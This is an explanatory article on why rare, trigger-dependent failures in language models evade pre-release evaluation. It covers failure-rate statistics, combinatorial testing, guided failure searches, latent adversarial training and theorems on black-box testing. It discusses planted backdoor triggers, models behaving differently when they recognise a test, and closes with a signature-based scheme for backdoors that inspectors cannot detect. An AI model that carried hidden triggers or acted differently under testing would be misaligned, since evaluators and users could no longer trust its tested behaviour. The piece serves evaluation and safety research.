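# Why rare failures inside AI models are hard to detect: opaque internals, too many cases and tests of typical behaviour

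## What a latent-space failure is and why a clean test says little about it

A large language model is a program that produces text, such as the replies of a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude. Before a company releases a model, it runs evaluations, in which it gives the model a set of prompts and checks the replies for errors, harmful advice and other unwanted behaviour. A model can pass and still misbehave after release if the misbehaviour appears only under unusual conditions or once in many thousands of replies. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the general view of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared, is that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. People who write about AI safety sometimes describe the missed faults as hidden in the model's "latent space". The phrase is a little misleading,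 and seeing why requires a rough idea of how a model gets from a prompt to a reply.

### From prompt to reply

Developers train a model on a very large amount of text, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers (the weights) until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The software cuts a user's prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists, using the weights and the surrounding text. Each list that a layer produces is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

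The model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the model will still pick the second about one time in ten, and the rest of the reply may then be quite different. The same prompt can therefore produce a good reply one time and a bad one the next, with no change to the model.

The latent space is the space of all activations a model could compute. If a layer's activation is a list of 4,000 numbers, it is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a prompt traces a path through such spaces from layer to layer. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *The Latent Space*, that the individual dimensions have no straightforward human meaning, so no single number stands for "the user is angry" or "this is a chemistry question". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations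 to neural activity in the brain, which carries information that nobody can easily decode. One reason activations are hard to decode is superposition, in which a model packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

### A failure of behaviour with an internal condition

A latent-space failure is a failure of behaviour, visible in what the model writes or does, that depends on an internal state ordinary tests seldom produce. Every reply, good or bad, comes from the model's activations, so such a failure is not a separate kind of object inside the model.

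Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts this into a formula. The model's output for an input x is

f(x) = g(x, z(x)),

where z(x) is an internal variable, either 0 or 1, that the model computes from the input. While z is 0, the model's outputs match those of a safe model exactly. When z is 1, the unsafe behaviour appears. The trigger is whatever sets z to 1: a code word that somebody planted in training, or an accident such as a particular language combined with a particular topic. Real models need not contain so clean a switch. The formula is useful because it isolates the tester's difficulty, which is that outputs on all the other inputs carry no trace of the fault.

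A harmless case from 2026, in which OpenAI's models began to mention goblins in their metaphors, has a looser version of the same structure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its uses of the word "goblin". The word was therefore nearly 80 times as frequent per reply with that personality as without it. During training, a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. No evaluation score dropped, and it was users and employees who noticed the habit. It also spread to replies without the personality, so the personality made the habit more likely but was not required for it.

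### Three senses of "rare"

A failure is *rare among prompts* when few prompts provoke it, even if those few do so reliably. For example, no seahorse emoji exists, yet GPT-5, Claude and other models responded as if one did, according to *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, which draws on an analysis by Theia Vogel. Someone who asks for a dolphin or crab emoji sees nothing wrong. Models also fail on a few simple arithmetic and counting problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) argues for establishing the problem size up to which a model makes no errors, because a sample of problems may miss the few that the model gets wrong.

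A failure is *rare among replies to one prompt* when the same prompt nearly always gets an acceptable answer but occasionally a bad one. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The chatbot refuses, and the fraudster keeps requesting new replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests, including this one. When they took one reply per request, always choosing the most probable token, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

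The remaining sense is *rare in testing but common in use*. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A buyer in a snowy region drives through snow on nearly every trip.

These senses fit into one quantity. Give each prompt x a probability p(x) of turning up and a probability q(x) that one reply to it is a failure (its elicitation probability). The chance that a random prompt gets a failing reply is then

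e = the sum of p(x) × q(x) over all prompts.

Here and below, *e* is this failure probability, not the base of natural logarithms. An *e* of one in 10,000 can arise because one prompt in 10,000 always fails, or because every prompt fails once in 10,000 replies. A tester who draws 10,000 fresh prompts and takes one reply to each has a 63% chance of seeing a failure in either case. If the tester instead draws 100 prompts and takes 100 replies to each, the chance falls to about 1% in the first case but stays at 63% in the second. Snow affects *e* through p(x), whose values differ between the test and use, so the same model has a different *e* in each.

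### The three reasons

Aurelius' *The Hidden Risks of Latent Space* gives three common reasons why testers don't find these failures: nobody can look directly inside a model, there are billions of potential edge cases, too many to try, and most evaluations cover typical outputs instead of stress-testing the model. Aurelius is selling a remedy, a network that rewards participants for finding failures, and it gives no data for any of these reasons, so they are best read as claims to check.

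Whether a model's internals are opaque matters because an inspector who could read z from the activations could look for the state itself, without waiting for the behaviour. How much of this is now possible is an empirical question.

A random sample is likely to miss failures when *e* is low, and *e* can be high or low whatever the number of possible cases. That number alone has little effect on a sample's precision. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters gets about the same precision in a country of ten million as in one of three hundred million. The number of cases becomes decisive when somebody wants a guarantee that no case fails, or wants to find the particular prompts that do.

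It is only partly true that tests measure typical behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write that evaluations across the industry generally use prompts chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial. They object that such evaluations cover too little, do not represent real use and are often recognisable as tests. A set of hard prompts tests for the failures its designers thought of, and it can miss other failures as easily as a set of ordinary prompts can.

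### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose each test has probability *e* of showing the failure. One test misses it with probability 1 − *e*. If the tests are independent, *m* of them all miss it with probability

(1 − e)^m.

A tester who wants to see the failure at least once with probability 1 − *h* needs this number to be no larger than *h*. Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(h) / ln(1 − e), and since ln(1 − e) is close to −e when *e* is small, the requirement is approximately

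m ≥ ln(1/h) / e.

For 95% confidence, *h* is 0.05 and ln(1/h) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/e tests. Going from 95% to 99% confidence only raises the 3 to 4.6, but a failure ten times as rare takes ten times as many tests.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated these chances for test sets of realistic size. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

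| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests all miss it | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | Tests needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

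A clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure that occurs once in a hundred replies (top row), but it is weaker evidence against rarer failures. Kaur also compares pairs of hypotheses about the failure rate. Someone who thinks a model is equally likely to fail at 1% or at 0.5% should, after 520 clean tests, put the probability of the 1% rate at about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

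### The rule of three

The same formula, read backwards, gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open. Set the probability of *n* clean tests to 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms and using the same approximation gives n × e ≈ 3, or e ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule came to AI from medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. The bound is 0.57%, or one reply in 174, for AdvBench's 520 prompts and one in 701 for 2,100 prompts.

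If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At a billion replies a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3 million failures a day. Real traffic can be higher. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. To lower the bound to one failure a day at a billion replies, the tester would need 3 billion clean tests, equal to three days of traffic. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes the same mismatch between evaluations on thousands of examples and products that may process billions of queries a day.

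The 3 million is an upper bound, not a forecast, though people easily confuse the two. If the true rate were above 0.3%, 1,000 clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, but the true rate may also be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds, which analysts use to be conservative, can backfire when people base further predictions or decisions on them. It recommends starting from a prior, which describes what one believed about the rate before the test, and including all the available information in it.

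Using a prior meant to assume nothing about the failure rate doesn't solve the problem, because there are several such priors and they give different estimates from the same data. One standard choice treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after 1,000 clean tests it gives an average estimate of about 0.1%, or a million failures a day. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.05%, or half a million. Experience with earlier versions of the model would be more useful than either prior if the new version is similar enough to them.

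### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n bound holds if the tests are independent, the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts the model receives in use, and the judge (the person, model or rule that decides whether a reply is a failure) makes no mistakes. Usually, none of these conditions is fully met.

Independence fails because test writers produce many prompts by rewording a few. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the next safely too, so the second test adds little. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)r, where *k* is the number of prompts in a family of rewordings and *r* is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 1,000 tests then count as roughly 294 independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises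 from 0.3% to about 1%, or 10 million failures a day. Kaur treats this as a first approximation, but any positive correlation raises the ceiling.

A judge that catches only half of the failures has a similar effect, doubling the ceiling to 0.6%. The definition of failure also matters a great deal in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which uses three: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus other failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. The model Gemma failed to refuse in about 14% of replies but produced almost no gibberish, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6%. A failure rate therefore describes a model under a particular scoring rule, and a stricter rule can make a rare failure common enough for a modest test to find.

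The assumption about the mix of prompts is the most fragile, because a larger test does not fix it. Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of prompts sets no upper limit on the failure rate in another, unless something links the two. Williams and colleagues report that models occasionally behave differently when they recognise a test, which complicates that link because the test itself suppresses the condition for the failure.

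A car's failure rate in testing can be far lower than its failure rate for a particular driver. Suppose that one test scene in 1,000 contains snow and that the car fails whenever it snows. There is a 37% chance that a set of 1,000 random scenes will contain no snow, and the tester will then report a failure rate of at most 0.3%, which is correct for that mix of scenes. Testing a million scenes would give an estimate very close to 0.1%, but the car would still fail on almost every trip for a driver in a snowy region.

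## Why every combination of conditions cannot be tried

It is easy to show that nobody can try every prompt. A typical vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, so a prompt of 20 tokens, or about 15 English words, offers 100,000 choices at each of 20 positions. The number of such prompts is

100,000^20 = (10^5)^20 = 10^100.

A machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26 of them.

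Almost all of these strings are gibberish, and many of the rest are paraphrases of one another. Counting the conditions that might change a model's behaviour is more informative. Suppose a tester describes each situation by 30 yes/no features, such as whether the user writes in English, whether the topic is medical, whether the user claims to be a professional and whether the model can run code. These features have 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Trying them all at one test a second would take 34 years.

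Now suppose that a failure appears only when 20 of the 30 features have exactly the right values, while the other ten make no difference. If the tester sets every feature by tossing a coin, the chance that a test meets the failure is

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. By the formula (1 − e)^m, the tester needs about 3.1 million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it.

How hard a failure is to find by random testing depends on how many conditions have to coincide, not on the total number of possible cases. With 300 features instead of 30, there would be about 2 × 10^90 cases, but the chance of triggering a failure that needs 20 features would still be one in a million per test. If the failure needed only three features, one random test in eight would trigger it, and 23 tests would give a 95% chance of seeing it.

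Failures are harder to find by sampling real traffic than by setting each feature with a coin toss. If one of the three necessary features is that the user writes in Welsh, a sample of ordinary prompts will seldom include it. A tester can deliberately include Welsh in half of the tests, but the share of tests that fail then no longer estimates how often the model fails in use.

### Covering every pair with eight tests

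Software engineers have a method for setting features deliberately, called combinatorial testing. They choose a strength *t*, such as 2 or 3, and build a list of tests in which every combination of values of every *t* features appears at least once. Mathematicians call the list a covering array. NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives the example of a network printing system with four settings of two values each. Trying everything takes 16 tests, but five are enough to cover every pair:

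| Test | Network | Browser | Time of day | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wired | Opera | morning | Mac |
| 2 | wireless | Firefox | afternoon | Mac |
| 3 | wireless | Opera | afternoon | Linux |
| 4 | wired | Firefox | afternoon | Linux |
| 5 | wireless | Firefox | morning | Linux |

For any two settings, each of the four combinations of their values occurs in at least one test. If the system crashes whenever somebody uses Firefox on a wireless network, it will crash in the second and fifth tests.

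The saving grows quickly with the number of features. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum number of tests for yes/no features, which several mathematicians had established independently around 1970. A set of *n* tests can cover all pairs among up to C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) features, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of *n*, rounded up. Seven tests can handle C(6, 4) = 15 features and eight can handle C(7, 4) = 35, so 30 features need eight tests.

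Eight tests can cover every combination of values for any two of up to 35 yes-or-no features. In the first test, every feature is "no". In the other seven, each feature is "yes" exactly four times, and no two features are "yes" in the same four tests. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, hence the limit. Any two features are both "no" in the first test. They are both "yes" in at least one other test, because two sets of four tests chosen from seven must overlap. Since the two sets are the same size but not identical, there is also a test in which only the first feature is "yes" and another in which only the second is.

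A covering array can cover every pair of the 30 features in eight tests, whereas trying every combination would take about a billion. About 37 random tests would also cover every pair with more than 95% probability. Most of the saving therefore comes from considering only pairs, though a covering array needs fewer tests than random testing and guarantees that every pair is covered.

That saving disappears when tests must cover combinations of many features at a time. As Lawrence and colleagues note, covering every combination of *t* yes/no features takes at least 2^t tests, since any *t* features have 2^t combinations of values. The minimum is 64 tests for six features at a time, which is still manageable, but it rises to 1,048,576 for 20, so even careful test design does not make it practical to check for every failure that needs 20 conditions.

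Covering arrays also don't help find failures that occur in only a small fraction of replies to the same prompt. One test per combination is reasonable for ordinary software, which usually behaves the same way each time, but a language model might need hundreds of tests per combination.

### How many conditions ordinary faults need

Combinatorial testing depends on the assumption that failures need only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) checked this assumption in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* by using records of real failures to count how many conditions had to hold together for each failure to appear. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions.

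One study compared 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data with the results of earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault required a combination of four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in any of the data required more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same limit for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

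If the limit holds for a system, testing every combination of up to six conditions is as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which gives 10^20 possible settings. They roughly estimate that 20,000 tests would cover every combination of values for any four inputs, and software can generate that many tests automatically.

These records cover only failures that somebody noticed and managed to explain. A fault that needs ten conditions may never be noticed, or may be recorded as a crash that nobody could reproduce. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough information to count the conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly addresses this problem by citing multiple studies in which covering all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive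 testing found. But exhaustive testing is possible only when a system has few settings, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about large systems. NIST adds that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

### Whether neural networks follow the same rule

The closest example to AI in these records is NASA's Remote Agent, which planned operations for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of the bugs that made it produce wrong plans or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface. However, Remote Agent was an expert system with explicit rules, and a language model has no similar rules.

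The best explanation for why few software bugs need many conditions to trigger them depends on how people write code. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn reproduce the observed pattern of faults with a model based on the branch conditions in programs, such as "if the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2, do this". Programmers seldom write a branch with 20 conditions, so few bugs need that many. A neural network has no such branches. It computes its outputs from sums over thousands of numbers, and in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) attribute the failures of well-trained networks to their statistical nature rather than to explicit logic errors.

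Accidental failures in neural networks may need few conditions. To misbehave only when 20 conditions coincide, a network would have to learn that particular combination, and ordinary training data would rarely teach it. The seahorse emoji failure, which needs only the right question, fits this view. But people noticed that failure, and failures that need many conditions are more likely to go unrecorded, which is also a concern with the medical recalls. The argument also doesn't apply to a planted trigger, which can depend on as many conditions as its author chooses.

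Even if the rule does hold for accidental failures, it is harder to apply in practice to language models than to microwave ovens. Kuhn and colleagues assume that inputs can be sorted into classes whose members all behave alike, so that testing one member is enough. But a model may respond differently to two prompts that have the same values of all 30 features if their wording differs. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a long conversation is such a sequence. The tester also has to write the list of features and may leave out an important one. If the list for a self-driving car omits the weather, a complete covering array of the other features can contain no tests in snow.

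Testing language models on all pairs or triples of nameable features therefore seems sensible, since it takes little work, but there is no basis yet for calling such testing exhaustive. Kuhn and colleagues ask for many more studies of other classes of software.

### Letting a generative model supply the features

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, avoid writing the list of features by hand. Their program, CIT4DNN, uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each training image into a few numbers and rebuilds an image from them. For handwritten digits, factors such as slant and stroke thickness affect these numbers. Researchers also call the space of these numbers a latent space, but it belongs to the image generator, not to the model under test. CIT4DNN is a black-box test and never uses the tested model's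 activations.

The generator for handwritten digits has nine factors. CIT4DNN divides each into 20 intervals of equal probability, which gives 20^9, or 512 billion, combinations. It then builds a covering array of strength 3, which includes every combination of intervals for any three factors. For each row, it picks a point, turns it into an image and runs two models trained for the same task on that image. If their predictions differ, the program counts a fault.

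Because the generator's factors roughly follow a bell curve, CIT4DNN can also aim for unusual images. A point unusually far from the centre of the space, or unusually close to it, corresponds to an image that the generator would rarely produce at random. Dola and colleagues compared the most common 99% of images with a rare region that random sampling reaches about once in 10,000 attempts:

| Data | Share of tests with a disagreement, common images | Share, rare images |
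|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving (Udacity) | 6.0% | 6.0% |

For digits, the number of faults found rose from 768 to 3,145 with only slightly more tests. In an hour, random sampling generated 1.5 billion digit images, of which about 158,000 fell in the rare region, and these still missed 12% of the three-way combinations. CIT4DNN covered every three-way combination with about 16,000 images in 74 seconds.

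CIT4DNN assumes that failures depend on a few of the factors the generator has learned. It also predicts that failures are denser where images are rare, and the results support this for four of the five data sets, but not for the driving data. Part of the increase may come from ambiguous images. A very unusual "4" may look as much like a 9, so two models can disagree without either being clearly wrong. The program misses cases in which both models make the same mistake. It would also be unlikely to find a trigger absent from the generator's training images, such as a sticker that somebody has trained a model to respond to. All five data sets contain images, so the results do not show how well the approach would work for text.

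Duan and colleagues instead assume that failures are common near the boundaries between classes. Their generator, LATTE, starts from a real image, such as a shirt, moves its compressed version part of the way towards that of an image from another class, such as a coat, and decodes the result. With 10,000 tests for each method, LATTE produced 4,726 disagreements on the clothing data and CIT4DNN produced 2,696. On the house numbers, the counts were 4,991 and 2,463.

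These counts show that searching near boundaries is productive, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would fail in use. In a separate experiment, Duan and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images for each of six models and counted the altered versions that changed the model's prediction. Every image had at least one. They describe these changes as signs of instability rather than definite errors, and they move each image at most halfway toward the other class because images beyond that point increasingly resemble that class. Even a picture halfway between a shirt and a coat may have no correct label. This problem affects a method's score more as the method gets better at finding borderline cases.

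### Searching outward from failures already found

Testers can search for failures in a language model by asking it questions and using its answers to decide what to ask next. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions in five existing benchmarks that cover general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. A second language model writes new questions and can check the correct answers with web search and a Python interpreter. Some of the new questions cover topics that the search has neglected, and others change a detail in an earlier question, such as a name or a number.

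To decide which question to build on, the program gives each one a score:

score = failures / tries + β × √(log N / tries).

"Tries" is the number of new questions already derived from this one, "failures" is how many of those the model got wrong, and *N* is the number of tries at the question one level up. The left-hand term raises the priority of questions whose variants often cause errors, the right-hand term raises the priority of questions the program has hardly explored, and the constant β sets the balance between them. Game-playing programs that use Monte Carlo tree search decide which moves to examine with the same kind of rule.

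Huang and colleagues ran 100 steps per benchmark on 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures measure how well the search finds hard questions, not how often the models err in ordinary use. Some of the counted errors may also come from faulty reference answers, since human reviewers judged only 93.6% of those answers correct. If all the faulty answers, about 6%, counted against the model, they would explain about a fifth of its failures where the rate was 31%.

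The main aim was to find groups of related failures, since a developer can do more with a pattern such as "miscounts items in nested lists" than with one wrong answer. Using a clustering program, Huang and colleagues found 19 groups among the failures their search produced for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with four among its failures on the original benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the numbers were 11 and two. Each set of Llama groups contained about 240 failures, so the search did not find more groups merely by collecting more failures. However, the number of groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that writes slight variations of a failed question tends to produce tight groups whether or not the model's weaknesses are grouped that way.

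Newer models had fewer weaknesses of this kind, and on narrower topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75% of the questions wrong on average in 16 groups, while GPT-5.2 got 29% wrong in five. One of GPT-5.2's groups was about hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised form of spectroscopy that a general test of scientific knowledge could easily leave out.

In ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that every failure has a neighbourhood of similar questions, each of which fails with probability at least p. The chance that *n* independent variants reveal another failure is then at least 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 20%, ten variants have at least an 89% chance of finding one. This uses the same calculation as the chance of missing a failure, but the assumed failure rate is high enough for a small number of tests to be useful.

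Their results suggest that the assumption holds for many failures but perhaps not for all. For the five models with published figures, the clustering program left between 32% and 51% of cases outside any group. Some of these may belong to groups that the search sampled too thinly, and others may be isolated. A planted code word is the extreme case of isolation, because sentences that nearly contain it may get normal replies, in which case the search has no signal to follow. The search also needs questions whose answers it can check, which rules out many of the failures that worry people about AI, such as subtly manipulative advice.

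### Training against perturbed activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) observe in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the space of inputs is too large to search, while a model's activations represent the concepts it uses more compactly. It may therefore be easier to provoke a failure by changing the activations than by finding the right prompt, so latent adversarial training changes the activations without searching for the triggering input.

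Split the model into two parts. The early layers *f* turn an input x into activations f(x), and the remaining layers *g* turn the activations into an output. For each training example with correct output y, the method looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes the output as wrong as possible. It then adjusts the weights so that the output stays right despite the change. In symbols, it chooses the weights to minimise

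the sum over examples of max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where the size of δ is at most ε.

*L* measures how wrong the output is, and ε limits how much the activations may change. Ordinary adversarial training differs only in adding the change to the input, as f(x + δ).

In the earlier formula, a change in the activations might switch the hidden variable z from 0 to 1 even when the trigger is absent. Training would then weaken the unsafe behaviour without anyone knowing the trigger. This works only if the unsafe state lies within distance ε of the activations that ordinary examples produce, and if the search finds it. The search looks for any change that spoils the output, so it may find an easier one and never change z. Some activations correspond to no possible input, so part of the training may protect the model against states that can't occur.

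Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training by planting triggers in models and then training the models further on clean data. Of the eight triggers in an image classifier, four were small patches and four were natural features of the pictures. They measured the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and resistance to attacks or triggers. By this measure, latent adversarial training improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for 18 kinds of attack not used in training, by 68% for the patches, and by only 1.5% for the natural features. In a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, it did about 1% better on both new attacks and planted triggers.

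The strong results are thus for image attacks and patches, while accidental triggers in a language model may more closely resemble natural features and text. The researchers also chose which layer to perturb by trying several and keeping one that gave good accuracy and robustness. A developer who does not know the hidden failure cannot check which layer works best against it.

In the chat model Llama-2-7B, some settings of both methods made the planted behaviour easier to trigger. A developer could not detect this without already having the trigger. Latent adversarial training is meant to repair a model, but it does not show whether the model had a hidden failure before training or still has one afterwards.

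Later versions try to reduce the computation the method needs or make it more precise. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lightweight alternative to updating all of a language model's weights. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses statements from a personality questionnaire. It searches for changes to the activations that push the model towards agreeing with undesirable statements, and trains the model to resist them. Targeting a particular behaviour makes the search less likely to turn up some other error instead. The developer still doesn't need to know the trigger, but now has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

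## What has been proved about testing a model from the outside

Covering arrays, guided searches and latent adversarial training all rely on failures having some helpful property, such as needing only a few conditions to occur or having similar failures nearby. Several researchers have proved theorems about what a tester can achieve without relying on any such property. These theorems apply to every possible testing method of a given kind.

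### Two models that give the same replies

Srivastava starts from the formula f(x) = g(x, z(x)), in which a hidden switch z turns on the unsafe behaviour. The switch is on for a share *e* of test inputs and a larger share *d* of deployment inputs. Each reply has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible), and *L* is the average loss with the switch on minus the average loss with it off. If the model always fails with the switch on and never fails with it off, *L* is 1 and *e* is the failure probability in testing, as before. The tester wants to estimate the average loss in deployment but sees only replies to test inputs.

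Suppose the tester receives one of two models. Model A is safe. Model B has the switch, and it replies exactly as A does whenever the switch is off. The argument then has three steps:

1. Each random test turns on B's switch with probability *e*, so *m* tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)^m.
2. If they all miss, B has given the same replies that A would have given. Any method of estimation must then produce the same number for both models.
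3. The correct numbers differ by at least d × L. Whatever the estimate is, its error for A and its error for B add up to at least that much, so it must be wrong by at least half of d × L for one of them.

From this, Srivastava derives a lower bound on the average error for whichever model the method handles worse:

error ≥ (dL/4)(1 − e)^m.

The three steps would justify dL/2 instead of dL/4. Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two because it first turns the estimate into a yes/no decision about which model the tester has.

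Suppose model A never fails, while model B fails once in 100,000 test replies (e = 0.00001) but once in ten deployment replies (d = 0.1). With L = 1 and 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.025 × 0.99, or about 2.5 percentage points. A tester who sees no failures and reports a deployment failure rate of 0% is right about A but wrong by ten points about B. A tester who reports 5% is wrong by five points about both.

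| Random tests | Chance that all of them miss the switch | Lower bound on the error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 0.9 |
| 300,000 | 5.0% | 0.1 |

The bound becomes small at around 3/e tests, which is also how many a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

The size of the error depends on *d*, whose value the theorem assumes. If the model received the same mix of inputs in deployment as in testing, *d* would equal *e* and the bound after 1,000 tests would fall from 0.025 to 0.0000025. The theorem is therefore mainly about the difference between testing and deployment, as with the car that is rarely tested in snow. It also assumes that the tester has no inputs from deployment, so a developer who can sample real conversations is in a better position.

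### Choosing each test in the light of earlier answers

Testers can follow up on suspicious replies, as Huang and colleagues' search does, rather than pick their inputs at random. Srivastava proves a separate bound for testers who choose each query after seeing all the earlier replies.

The proof uses an unsafe model whose triggers lie scattered among the inputs without any pattern. The model assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the switch turns on if that number is below *e*. The numbers come from a polynomial with *m* secret coefficients. Two points are not enough to determine a parabola, which has three coefficients, and in the same way *m* − 1 values of this polynomial reveal nothing about its value at any other input. A tester who has sent 999 queries without a hit has thus learned nothing about where to look next. Each query hits a trigger with probability *e*,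 however cleverly the tester chooses it, and the chance of any hit in *m* queries is at most m × e. The resulting bound is

error ≥ (eL/4)(1 − me).

With the same numbers as before, this bound is about 0.0000025, which is 10,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. It is proportional to *e* because scattering the triggers evenly also makes them rare in deployment. On average, the unsafe model fails in one deployment reply in 100,000, so a tester who reports a failure rate of zero is nearly right.

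At a billion replies a day, that would still mean 10,000 failures a day, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a large surprise after release.

The construction is designed to remove the clues that a search like Huang and colleagues' depends on, so the result does not show that adaptive testing is useless on real models.

### A trigger that only a secret can produce

In Srivastava's paper, the large gap between testing and deployment reappears for adaptive testers only under a cryptographic assumption about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The standard example is multiplying two large primes, which is far easier than recovering them from their product. Some one-way functions have a trapdoor, a secret that makes them easy to reverse.

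Suppose every input has two parts, x and y, and the model's switch turns on when a one-way function maps y to x. If each part is 128 bits long, a random pair turns on the switch with probability 1 in 2^128, so *e* is practically zero. Somebody who knows the function's trapdoor can work out a matching y for any x. If that person prepares every deployment input this way, the switch is always on and *d* is 1.

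Srivastava notes that this fails if the tester can compute the function in its easy direction. The tester could pick any y, calculate the matching x and submit the pair. If the tester sees only replies, a long random password would work just as well as a one-way function, since nobody could guess it. Cryptography matters when the tester can also read the model's weights and might find a password stored there.

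In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

Snoogle can do this with a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it decides as a model without the backdoor would. The model contains the public key but not the secret one, so the bank could read every weight and still be unable to write an application that triggers the backdoor. Seeing other people's doctored applications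 would not help it write a new one.

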